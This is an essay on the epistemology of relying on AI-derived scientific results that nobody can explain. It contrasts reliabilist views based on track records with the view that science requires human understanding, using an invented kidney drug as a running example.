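# Relying on AI-derived scientific results that nobody can explain

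## What it means that nobody can explain a result

AI systems now produce predictions, drug candidates and mathematical proofs that pass the available checks but that nobody can explain. Anyone who would use them has to decide when passing those checks is enough. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer program can check line by line. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) classes such results as verified but not yet understood.

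A result is unexplained if no human can say why it holds, whether or not anyone has checked it. This can happen in three ways. Nobody may know how the system reached its output. Nobody may know the mechanism, meaning the parts and causes in the world that produce the effect. Or a complete written argument may exist but be too long for anyone to follow. People tend to call all three a "black box", but they need different remedies. For example, working out how a neural network made a prediction about a disease may teach biologists nothing about the disease itself, and laboratory experiments can't shorten a proof.

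### Opacity

The usual definition of opacity predates today's AI. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of creature X is. Humphreys had in mind simulations that run through more calculations than any team of people could retrace.

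On this definition, opacity is always relative to somebody. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses this to separate cases that call for different responses. A bank's customer may not know why a system turned down a credit card application, even though the bank could find out. With many neural networks, the experts do not know either, and in the worst case they could not find out. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people also lack access to many of their own brain processes, even where they can track the inputs and outputs. If opacity alone were enough to disqualify a result, people could not trust their own eyesight either.

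Humphreys's definition applies to a process as a whole. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides the opposite property, transparency, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

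Creel argues persuasively that a system can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but the field missed coding errors in them until a team compared their outputs. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. Engineers know the procedure by which a neural network learns, and in a small network they can trace an input through every unit, but they cannot state the rule that the network has learned, even if the code and the learned weights are published.

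### One compound, three gaps

An invented drug candidate shows that the gaps really are separate. Call it K, and suppose that it slows the scarring of diseased kidneys.

In one version of the story, chemists train a neural network on the measured effects of many thousands of molecules, and it ranks K highest. Nobody can say what about K's structure raised its score. Biochemists then find K lodged in an enzyme that drives scarring. Mice bred without the enzyme scar much less, and K doesn't reduce their scarring any further. Nobody can explain the ranking any better than before, but the biochemists can now explain how K reduces scarring, with an argument that fits on a page.

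In another case, no network is involved. A robot drips each of ten thousand compounds onto cultured kidney cells and measures how much scar protein the cells make, and a ten-line program sorts the measurements from lowest to highest. K comes first, and later it works in patients. Anyone could redo the sort by hand, so it is clear how K was chosen. The only thing missing is the mechanism, since nobody has any idea what K does inside the cell.

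Sometimes an argument is merely too long. Suppose chemists know all about K, including the liver enzyme that breaks it down, and want to know whether any combination of 24 common medicines could push K above a safe level in the blood. Their program goes through all 2^24 combinations, about 16.8 million, and prints a short derivation from accepted equations for each one. A pharmacologist can check any one derivation in a minute, but checking them all would take nearly a century of eight-hour days. The rule, the code and the mechanism are all familiar, but nobody can hold the whole argument in mind.

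The real cases of this last kind come from mathematics. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program has checked every step. Such proofs can be very long. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the proof of the hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic made with the company's model Claude is about 17 million lines long.

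Whether the long derivation about K counts as opaque under Humphreys's definition depends on whether each of the 16.8 million cases is a "relevant element". He allows that one reader of a proof may see a step as part of its justification while another finds it too trivial to count. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later reworded the definition, in a version that Müller quotes, so that a process is opaque to anyone who cannot survey every step of the justification. The derivation is plainly opaque by that definition. It seems more useful, though, to keep the word for processes whose relevant steps a person does not or cannot know, and to treat length separately, because someone who knows the rule can spot-check the cases or have a second program redo them, while someone facing a learned rule that nobody can state has far fewer ways to check it.

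Process and mechanism are independent in real cases as well as in the invented example. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first separates photographs of melanomas from photographs of harmless moles. Extensive medical evidence already links a mole's appearance to cancer, so doctors can use the network to explain why a given mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, predicts future illnesses from medical records more accurately than its competitors did, but it seems in part to track earlier doctors' decisions, such as ordering a test, so it doesn't satisfactorily explain why a patient falls ill. The third guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers offered its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although by their own account many of the features it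 used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

Sullivan concludes that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, limits understanding here more than opacity does. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report a counterargument by Srećković and colleagues that opacity hides the correlations a model uses, so nobody can design the experiments needed to establish causes from them. This is a fair point about how hard the search for a mechanism will be, but it does not show that the search must fail. In the melanoma case, researchers had done much of that work before the network existed.

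### Reliability and understanding

People can judge a process by its results without closing any of these gaps. The reliability of a process is the share of its outputs that are right over a stated range of cases. People estimate that share from the process's track record, which is its observed successes and failures. If chemists test 200 of the network's predictions and 190 turn out right, the estimate is 95 percent. If the 200 were a random sample of the molecules in question, the true figure is probably between about 91 and 97 percent.

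The assumption matters more than the margin of error. If all 200 were small molecules, the estimate applies only to small molecules. These are the network's tested range, the kinds of cases on which someone has compared its predictions with what happened. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which people trained or tested a model and the cases on which they use it. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network, for use inside a climate model, that was highly accurate in tests but failed once the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data.

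Checking a single result is different from estimating a rate. A finding is verified when somebody has checked its correctness by accepted methods, whether or not anyone understands it. Heidari and Mohseni count replication and formal proof-checking among these methods, but add that verification does not guarantee truth. A proof checker, for instance, shows only that the formal version of a statement has been proved, and only if the checker itself is sound.

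Understanding a result means more than verifying that it is true. It means being able to explain the result, say when it would fail and apply it to new cases. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, favour treating understanding as a practical achievement that comes in degrees, which fits the case of K rather well. A doctor who can predict that K will not help patients whose scarring has some other cause understands K to some extent, even if she could not draw the enzyme. Chess provides an example of strong performance with very little understanding. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the concern that scientists may end up with theories that resemble the best chess engines, which no human can beat and whose workings do not map onto the concepts human players use.

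A post-hoc explanation can restore some understanding. It is an account of what a trained model relies on, which a separate method produces after training. Creel discusses one such method, LIME, which probes a model from outside and fits a simple linear rule to its behaviour around a single case. The rule describes the model, so if the model makes predictions about kidneys, we need evidence about kidneys to know whether the rule describes them too.

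How much a lack of understanding matters depends partly on what scientific theories are for. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and that nobody needs to believe them true. An instrumentalist judges a theory of the atom only by whether its predictions match the measurements. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. If a theory of the atom predicts well, a realist concludes that atoms probably exist and are more or less as the theory describes them.

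### Testing, acting and building

The intended use of a result also matters. Suppose that one molecule in a thousand slows scarring, but one in ten of those the network recommends does. A laboratory that can test a hundred molecules should expect about ten successes from the network's list, compared with 0.1 from a random selection. A system that is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore be excellent for choosing what to test next, because the test catches each mistake and only one experiment is lost.

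Acting on a result requires stronger evidence. No sensible doctor would prescribe from that list, because the mistakes would harm patients, some of whom could not recover. To justify giving K to patients, doctors need evidence about K itself, usually from clinical trials. Once they have it, the network's overall hit rate adds little.

Building further claims on a result carries a less visible danger. If an argument needs ten findings, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A wrong assumption about why K works could also mislead every team that relies on that assumption to design a new drug, even while K itself keeps helping patients. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore let doctors use a treatment that has succeeded in trials before anyone understands it, but would require researchers to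 disclose when an argument rests on a finding nobody understands, so that later papers don't treat the finding as understood.

Ting and colleagues use an older division of scientific work into generating ideas, deciding which to pursue and accepting them as established. Pursuit corresponds to choosing what to test, and acceptance is close to building. Their scheme describes how research proceeds, so it has no obvious place for acting, where most of the harm would occur. A doctor, for example, can prescribe K without accepting any theory of how it works.

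### Where the views part

There are three main views about when an unexplained result deserves reliance. The first is that a good track record is enough. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend a careful version of this view in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, arguing that astronomers can establish an opaque method's reliability from its performance over a specified range of conditions, provided that other methods give independent checks. The second is that science needs human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni hold that an archive of correct findings no one can explain would lack one of the things science exists to provide, even if AI were more accurate than every human researcher. The third is that an unexplained output is a lead to be tested, and any justification for it comes from the tests. Sullivan recommends roughly this for the patterns in Deep Patient, which researchers could follow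 up with clinical trials and long-term studies.

Hardly anyone objects to using an opaque system to decide what to test. People disagree about acting on its unexplained results or building on them, and that disagreement involves several questions that have to be settled more or less separately. Does predictive success show that a model is right about the world, and is quantum physics a precedent for using a model without agreeing on that? Will a model that has worked on familiar cases also work on unfamiliar ones, and can outsiders trust the published record as it stands? May doctors use a treatment before anyone knows how it works? Does a machine-checked proof need a person who understands it, and can researchers recover an explanation after the fact?

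Each view has a difficult case among these. People who rely on track records have trouble with unfamiliar conditions, which the record doesn't cover. Those who insist on understanding have to allow for lithium, which Heidari and Mohseni concede doctors prescribe without a complete explanation of how it works. And those who treat every output as only a lead have to say what further test a proof could need once a program has checked all of it.

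## The view that a good track record is enough

Few people who use a pocket calculator could explain how it works out a square root, and nobody thinks they should check the answer by hand. People who think a good track record is enough would treat AI systems the same way. They hold that if a system has usually been right on similar cases, its users may rely on its next answer, and that an explanation would be welcome but not necessary.

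### Justification from a reliable process

The philosophical basis for this view is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true rather than false beliefs. A woman who sees a cup on the table in good light is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has never heard of the retina. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

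On the standard version of this view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even if the believer doesn't know that it is. That standard works for eyesight but is too weak for science. Suppose two chemists each pick one of a hundred untested neural networks at random, and only the first gets a reliable one. On the standard version, only she is justified in believing her network's predictions, although both chemists have the same evidence. Durán and Formanek therefore also require scientists to give their colleagues reasons for thinking a computation reliable, though not to follow its every step. The methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. If a simulation of a city uses a faulty random-number generator to place residents, for example, its results will be untrustworthy however good the rest of the program is.

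Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends. This seems a smaller problem than it sounds, because in practice the chain usually ends at something nobody in the dispute doubts, such as arithmetic or a repeated measurement.

### Evidence of reliability

They call the amended view computational reliabilism. For simulations, they list four sources of reliability:

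- **Verification and validation.** Programmers verify a simulation by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its output with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see which results they all share.
- **A history of successes and failures.** A technique that has worked in many earlier programs brings some credit with it, though perhaps not into a very different field.
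- **Expert knowledge.** This is usually the weakest source because experts can be idiosyncratic, but it matters more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the map into cells linked by travel and assumed that people within a cell mixed evenly. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people infected was 5 to 10 percent larger in the one with even mixing. A health ministry would therefore have better reason to rely on the predicted timing than on the predicted size. However, both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement would not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

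In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three groups. Technical performance includes accuracy, error handling and data quality. Scientific practice covers the expertise of the people who built the system and how far they drew on accepted theories and concepts. The third group is social and includes replication, debate and scrutiny by other scientists. He considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient.

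He illustrates this with a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original score was probably not a fluke. Durán objects that the network had no connection to anything known about crime, and that however accurate it was, nobody could be justified in believing that someone is a criminal from facial features alone.

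A reliabilist can make the same criticism without giving up on track records. The shuffling test showed that the two collections of photographs differed, but not whether the difference came from criminality or from something else, such as how the photographs were gathered. Wu and Zhang had a track record only for sorting those collections, but they claimed to have found a law about faces in general.

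Durán's more favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that links diseases, genes and drugs using databases and published research. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with already weak immune systems, and the researchers accepted that limit. Durán thinks such debates help make a system reliable. He also imagines a version of BenevolentAI that found the drug from patterns in data alone, with no medical theory built in. He argues that researchers should not believe that version's suggestion until they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and clinical trials have shown that the drug works.

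It is debatable, then, whether he thinks a track record is enough. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but depends on how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. His indicators are probably best read as evidence about whether a good record will continue. For the theory-free version of BenevolentAI, he recommends something very close to treating its output as only a lead.

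### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

The bolder position, that measured accuracy should usually outweigh explanation, is most persuasive in medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors seldom know that much, and plausible explanations have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not. Many researchers expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than the comparison group.

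In a field like this, a careful test is a better guarantee than a plausible explanation. Insisting on an explanation can also mean using a less accurate system. Among 1,000 patients with a tumour, an opaque system that detects 95 percent of tumours misses 50 patients, while a simpler system that detects 90 percent misses 100. A hospital that picks the simpler one because its doctors can understand it is accepting 50 more missed tumours. Doctors, too, often cannot explain how they weigh a patient's age, history and other illnesses, and hospitals can measure a program's error rate more easily than a doctor's.

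Defenders of this view usually add that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task it has been tested on. A well-known network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, and they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Durán argues from this case that statistical accuracy isn't enough, since doctors had assumed that the predictions compared patients who received the same care. But one could equally say that the network reliably predicted who dies under normal hospital practice, and that the mistake was to treat its predictions as showing who would die without treatment, which nobody had tested.

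This is a good defence, but it requires knowledge that the accuracy score doesn't provide. To tell which of the two questions the network was answering, somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma.

Another objection is that doctors treat the patients, and they may misread an opaque system or ignore it when it is right. A less accurate system might then save more lives if doctors could tell when to overrule it. This is a reason to measure the doctor and the system together. In a related proposal within computational reliabilism, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability.

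### Whom to trust when nobody understands

Scientists constantly rely on colleagues whose work they could not check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI disrupts this practice. On a widely held account, such reliance requires trust, and people can trust only someone who can answer for what they did. A biologist can trust a statistician in this sense, but if nobody can know what a network has learned, the biologist has no one to trust to understand it.

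In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) replies that depending on opaque AI raises no new problem, and offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that users need good empirical evidence that the network is reliable in the context in question, and trustworthy researchers who gathered that evidence properly. They don't need to trust that anyone understands the network. Protein science already had a way to gather such evidence through CASP, a regular contest in which teams have, since 1994, predicted protein structures before the experimental answers are public. Assessors can score the predictions without knowing how a team produced them.

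Ortmann's reply seems right about trust. We rely on the people who tested the network instead of people who understand it, and testers can answer for their work as well as any statistician can. But this doesn't show that a good track record is all science needs. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and that such knowledge can be strongly opaque, but argues that predictions alone count as scientific knowledge only if scientists could derive them from established principles.

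### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning is not similar enough to a calculator or a trusted colleague to be relied on for the same reasons. He also does not think that past accuracy alone justifies relying on it. Developers normally test a network on cases drawn from the same source as its training data. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on such a test but behave quite differently in use, and because the networks are opaque, developers have trouble telling which ones to discard. In some fields, extreme cases are also so common and varied that even a large test set will leave many of them out.

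Some instruments work through a physical process, as when radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a Geiger counter or mercury expands in a warming thermometer. People can rely on such instruments without a theory of how they work. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain refraction. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure, and scientists rely on them because they know the mathematical principles behind the procedure and when those principles apply. Duede points out that a trained network has neither kind of support, because it is a mathematical function with no physical process tying its answers to the world, and nobody knows what principles it has learned.

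Experts give reasons for their claims. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons in some sense, nobody can examine them.

Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, provides much of the reliabilist reply by proposing to judge AI by the same norms as scientific instruments. Her example is nuclear magnetic resonance, in which chemists place a protein in a strong magnetic field and infer its shape from the radio signals its atoms give off. Nobody can look at the atoms to check the result. Scientists trust the technique because they have a theory of how it works, repeated runs agree, and other instruments give matching results. Opaque networks can also be checked by repetition and against other instruments, as when biologists compare a predicted protein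 structure with one they have measured. But scientists mostly lack a theory of how these networks work, so the networks' results have less support than those from nuclear magnetic resonance.

How much this matters depends on the subject. A trained network, like a thermometer, will normally give the same output for the same input, but the connection between a network's input and the thing it is supposed to indicate can change. In a thermometer, a law of nature keeps that connection constant. The physics of protein folding doesn't vary between laboratories either, so the comparison with instruments is fairly good there, at least for familiar kinds of protein. In the pneumonia case, the connection between asthma and survival depended on hospital policy, which managers could change quickly.

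The reply about experts is that many of them cannot state their reasons. A radiologist may see at a glance that a scan looks wrong, and her colleagues rely on her because she has so often been right. The chain of trust can therefore end with someone who has test results rather than a proof. Duede himself thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that the justification is of a new kind, and he expects it to come partly from experiments on the networks. He and the reliabilists disagree mainly about whether this justification fits the old categories. They agree that a high score on a standard test set is not enough.

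### Reliable over which cases?

Reliabilists face a much older difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any single prediction belongs to many classes, and the process that produced it may be more reliable for some classes than for others.

The network that recommended K, the invented kidney drug, got 190 of 200 test predictions right, or 95 percent. Suppose that 180 of the test molecules were small and simple, and the network was right about 177 of them, or 98 percent. The other 20 contained a large ring of atoms, and it was right about 13 of those, or 65 percent. K contains a large ring. Did the prediction about K come from a process that is right 95 percent of the time or 65 percent?

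Narrowing the class has no obvious stopping point, even though the narrower class looks like the better choice. Of the 20 ringed molecules, perhaps only three also contain sulphur, as K does. The class that contains only K has a reliability of either 100 percent or zero, depending on whether the prediction is true, which is what the chemists wanted to find out. Narrower classes also contain fewer cases, which makes their reliability harder to estimate. Even with 13 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent.

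In practice, scientists sensibly pick the narrowest class of cases that has enough tests and whose members are alike in whatever affects the errors. But they can't identify those features from the track record alone. A chemist separates out the ringed molecules because she knows something about molecules. Durán accepts that a system may be only locally reliable, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose advice often failed to match that of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Similarly, the claim "AlphaFold2 is reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of protein. Agarwal and McShan, in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*, assess it separately for proteins that are not rigid and globular.

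### What 300 clean tests show

Even a perfect record only puts an upper limit on a system's likely error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of making no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p, which gives a value very close to 3/n.

With 300 tests and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 percent. A system that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. This is what 95 percent confidence in the bound means. Stronger claims need many more tests, and under the same rule a bound of one error in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests without a failure.

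Suppose a tenth of later uses fall outside the tested range. The record places no limit on the error rate there, so it could be 100 percent. The overall error rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9 percent. The real figure may be far lower, but the 300 tests are not evidence that it is.

More tests of the same kind would barely help. Even after three million perfect tests inside the range, the overall error rate could still be about 10 percent. Adding 30 perfect tests outside the range to the original 300 would help far more, because they would bound the error rate there at about 10 percent. The overall bound would then fall to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9 percent, though the confidence that both bounds hold is only about 90 percent. Better still, the developers could have drawn the original 300 tests at random from the uses that people would actually make of the system.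 About 30 would then have been unfamiliar cases, and a perfect score would have bounded the overall error rate at 1 percent.

### What the view has to assume

A track record carries over to new uses only if the tests resemble those uses in every respect that affects how often the system is wrong. This is a big assumption, and models have failed badly where it was false. The tests must also be independent. If the 300 test molecules are really ten near-copies each of 30 molecules, the bound on the error rate may be closer to 10 percent than to 1. Finally, the system must stay the same. If a company retrains its network, the old record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

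Someone must also have scored the tests correctly and reported the failures along with the successes, and outsiders often cannot confirm that this was done. Lastly, an error rate counts all errors equally. Durán notes Humphreys's worry about errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but very serious when they happen. A system that is right about 99.9 percent of patients would have an excellent record even if its advice killed the other 0.1 percent.

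None of these assumptions requires anyone to understand how the system works. A hospital that reads thousands of scans a year can check a random sample every month and will find out fairly soon if the system's accuracy has dropped. The view is strongest in settings like this, where cases are numerous, similar and easy to check. It is much less useful for a single result unlike anything the system has produced before, such as a drug that works in a completely new way, because the estimate of that result's reliability depends largely on which past results it is compared with.

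## The view that science needs human understanding

A hospital could test an AI system on thousands of cases, recheck it every month and never learn why its predictions are correct. Reliabilists see nothing wrong with that. Their main opponents think science would be failing at part of its job if it left the predictions unexplained, even if every one were correct.

Heidari and Mohseni argue for this view by imagining an oracle that answers any question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein nobody has imaged. But it gives no reasons, and people may be unable to work them out. Heidari and Mohseni agree that we should use its answers, but worry that nobody could explain why the vaccine works or carry on if the oracle went away.

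In their example, Heidari and Mohseni deliberately assume an AI that does the main work of science more efficiently than people do, with fewer mistakes and less bias. They make no assumption about whether it shares human values. Many other arguments for human-led research rely on AI's mistakes, so they weaken as the systems improve.

In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist Deutsch had earlier imagined a weaker oracle that could only predict the results of experiments. It could predict that a spaceship would explode on take-off, but engineers would have to understand the ship to prevent the explosion. Deutsch concluded that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. This is a good argument against instrumentalism, but it has less force against a machine that also produces designs. Heidari and Mohseni's oracle could provide plans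 for a ship that flies, so they can't argue that people need explanations to get things that work, at least while the oracle is available.

### What understanding is supposed to provide

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding" of the world, in the service of human ends. In their sense, people understand a claim if they can explain it and its limits, challenge it and if necessary reject it, and keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system. The understanding is collective because no one person has to grasp everything. One biochemist may know what K, the invented kidney drug, does to its enzyme, while a doctor knows which patients it helps. But if nobody grasps anything, the group has no understanding. Storing the results doesn't make understanding durable, since, as Stuart writes in *A New Account of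 Pragmatic Understanding*, "standing in an archive isn't the same as understanding history". It lasts only if each generation teaches the next.

They give three reasons for wanting human understanding. It is valuable in itself, as an achievement beyond having the right answer. It is also useful, because people who know why something works can anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they rely on. Finally, a society needs understanding to govern itself, because its members must be able to contest the claims it acts on.

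The last reason draws on the worry that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it, which Heidari and Mohseni credit to Evans and Duede's 2025 article "After science". Biologists had a similar worry before modern AI. In 2004, Carl Woese warned that a society endangers itself if it lets science slip into "changing the living world without trying to understand it", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion*.

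Heidari and Mohseni go further and say that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. That seems too strong, because people can contest a treatment by pointing to its results. The trials that discredited radical mastectomy would have counted against it whatever anyone believed about how cancer spreads. Understanding mostly helps people contest a treatment before there are results.

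### Which tasks researchers may hand over

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from this aim. First, researchers may give a task to AI only if scientists as a group will still be able to explain, defend and argue against the results without its help, and will keep the skills this takes. Second, accountable humans must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

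Under this test, AI has the most freedom in checking. It may rerun an analysis or trace every quotation in a study back to the original interview, because such checks don't by themselves produce new understanding. It has the least freedom in interpretation, because a team that simply adopts an AI's reading of its data is trusting the system about what the data mean. For much of the work in between, AI's role depends on the field. In a systematic review of a well-organised literature, most of the understanding comes from combining the studies, so AI can find and screen them. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so replacing her with AI would change the research.

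Nobody can see whether a scientist chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore prefer to test people in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where they must defend their work without AI. Heidari discloses that she adopted the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions with minor changes, which her own standard allows if she can defend it.

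The rules are stricter for beginners, who should do the skill-building work themselves until they are competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs, and had not saved significant time. *The Industrialization of Research* argues that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities have an incentive to hire fewer students, and eventually there may be too few experts to correct the AI.

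One experiment with programmers is weak evidence of a decline across generations. The economic argument is more worrying, because each university could be acting sensibly while the field as a whole loses its experts. But AI doesn't have to weaken expertise. Stuart treats practical understanding as a skill people work to develop, such as spotting tumours on an X-ray, and argues that scientists can use AI to improve their own skills.

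### Using findings before anyone understands them

Heidari and Mohseni consider a verified finding understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They expect the share of findings that are understood to fall if AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, and suggest treating the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI.

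The share of findings that scientists understand can mislead, though. Suppose a field has 1,000 verified findings and scientists understand 900 of them. AI adds another 9,000, and scientists manage to explain 900 of those. The share they understand has fallen from 90 to 18 percent, but they now understand twice as many findings as before. The situation is worse if they are also losing the skills they used to explain the first 900.

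Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap between what AI systems find and what humans can explain. A paper announcing an AI system's finding should state whether any human can explain why it works. Anyone who later relies on a finding that nobody understands should disclose this. Funders should pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities should credit it as research. Since nobody can explain everything, this work should start with findings whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that bear on what society should pursue.

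In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, Zittrain (2019) argues that we should worry about AI's correct answers as well as its mistakes. In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), he describes answers without explanations as a debt and gives the example of aspirin. Chemists discovered it in the late nineteenth century, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late twentieth.

The comparison is useful because unexplained results can interact. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If nobody knows how the drugs work, doctors can find a dangerous pair only by testing it or by seeing patients harmed. Someone who knew that two drugs block the same enzyme could predict the problem. But unlike a bank loan, which must be repaid, an unexplained result that keeps working in every use may never cause any harm. Zittrain's metaphor is a good reason to keep track of unexplained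 results, but it doesn't show that scientists must eventually explain them all.

### Mistaken beliefs about understanding

The labels work only if scientists can tell whether they understand a result. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, collect evidence that people are bad at this. In one experiment, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, without any basis. In other studies, people who looked up explanations on the internet overestimated what they themselves knew, as did students who had answered test questions with AI assistance.

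Messeri and Crockett say a scientist has an "illusion of explanatory depth" when she wrongly thinks she understands something because her model predicts it accurately. A team could honestly mislabel K as understood in this way. Heidari and Mohseni reply in effect that other people can catch a false claim of understanding by questioning the team. That should work if the questions are hard enough. A fluent story about an enzyme is easy to produce, so a reviewer would do better to ask which patients K will fail to help and then check the answer.

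The experiments just described tested internet users and students, not working scientists, so it is unclear how often scientists make this mistake. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) supports developing AI scientists but raises the same concern. It also holds that people do science to understand nature, and warns against "generating papers without understanding them".

Messeri and Crockett also worry about monocultures, an idea they take from farming. A field planted with a single crop is efficient but vulnerable to pests. Likewise, if scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI, they may neglect other hypotheses while believing they are exploring every possibility. They may also treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its training data and its developers' assumptions.

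Reliabilists, too, should worry when laboratories rely on the same AI model, because they count agreement between methods as evidence. If ten laboratories use one model to confirm a result, all ten may have repeated the same mistake. Laboratories can fix this without anyone understanding the result, for example by having some of them run physical experiments.

### How much of the dispute is left

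The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both would let doctors prescribe K once it has succeeded in trials, even if nobody knows how it works, much as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without understanding it.

Heidari and Mohseni may still disagree with reliabilists about results that nobody has checked individually. Suppose the network makes 10,000 predictions, chemists test a random 200, and 190 are right. A reliabilist would expect about 9,300 of the other 9,800 to be right, and might use them wherever a 5 percent error rate is tolerable. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to act on verified findings, but it isn't clear whether an untested prediction from a well-tested network counts as one. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that the protein system AlphaFold generates predictions that nobody has tested experimentally, so this uncertainty affects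 a large class of results.

They also disagree about what should happen once a result works. A reliabilist sees explaining K as one research project among many, to fund if it looks likely to be useful. Heidari and Mohseni consider the work unfinished until people understand K, even if the most important explanations have to come first. They would also restrict how researchers find new results, whereas a reliabilist would accept handing a whole investigation to a system with a good enough record.

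### The cost in lives

These restrictions could lead to deaths by delaying discoveries. If an AI system working alone would find K two years sooner than a team that follows the two-part test, and K would prevent 500 deaths a year, then following the test would result in 1,000 more deaths. Letting doctors use K before anyone understands it wouldn't help these patients, because K would not have been found yet.

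For such cases, Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, on which researchers may skip understanding and leave the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives would have to decide democratically to use the track. Researchers would have to disclose that they are using it, and the results would get priority for later explanation. Humans would keep control over which questions to ask and what the answers mean for human ends.

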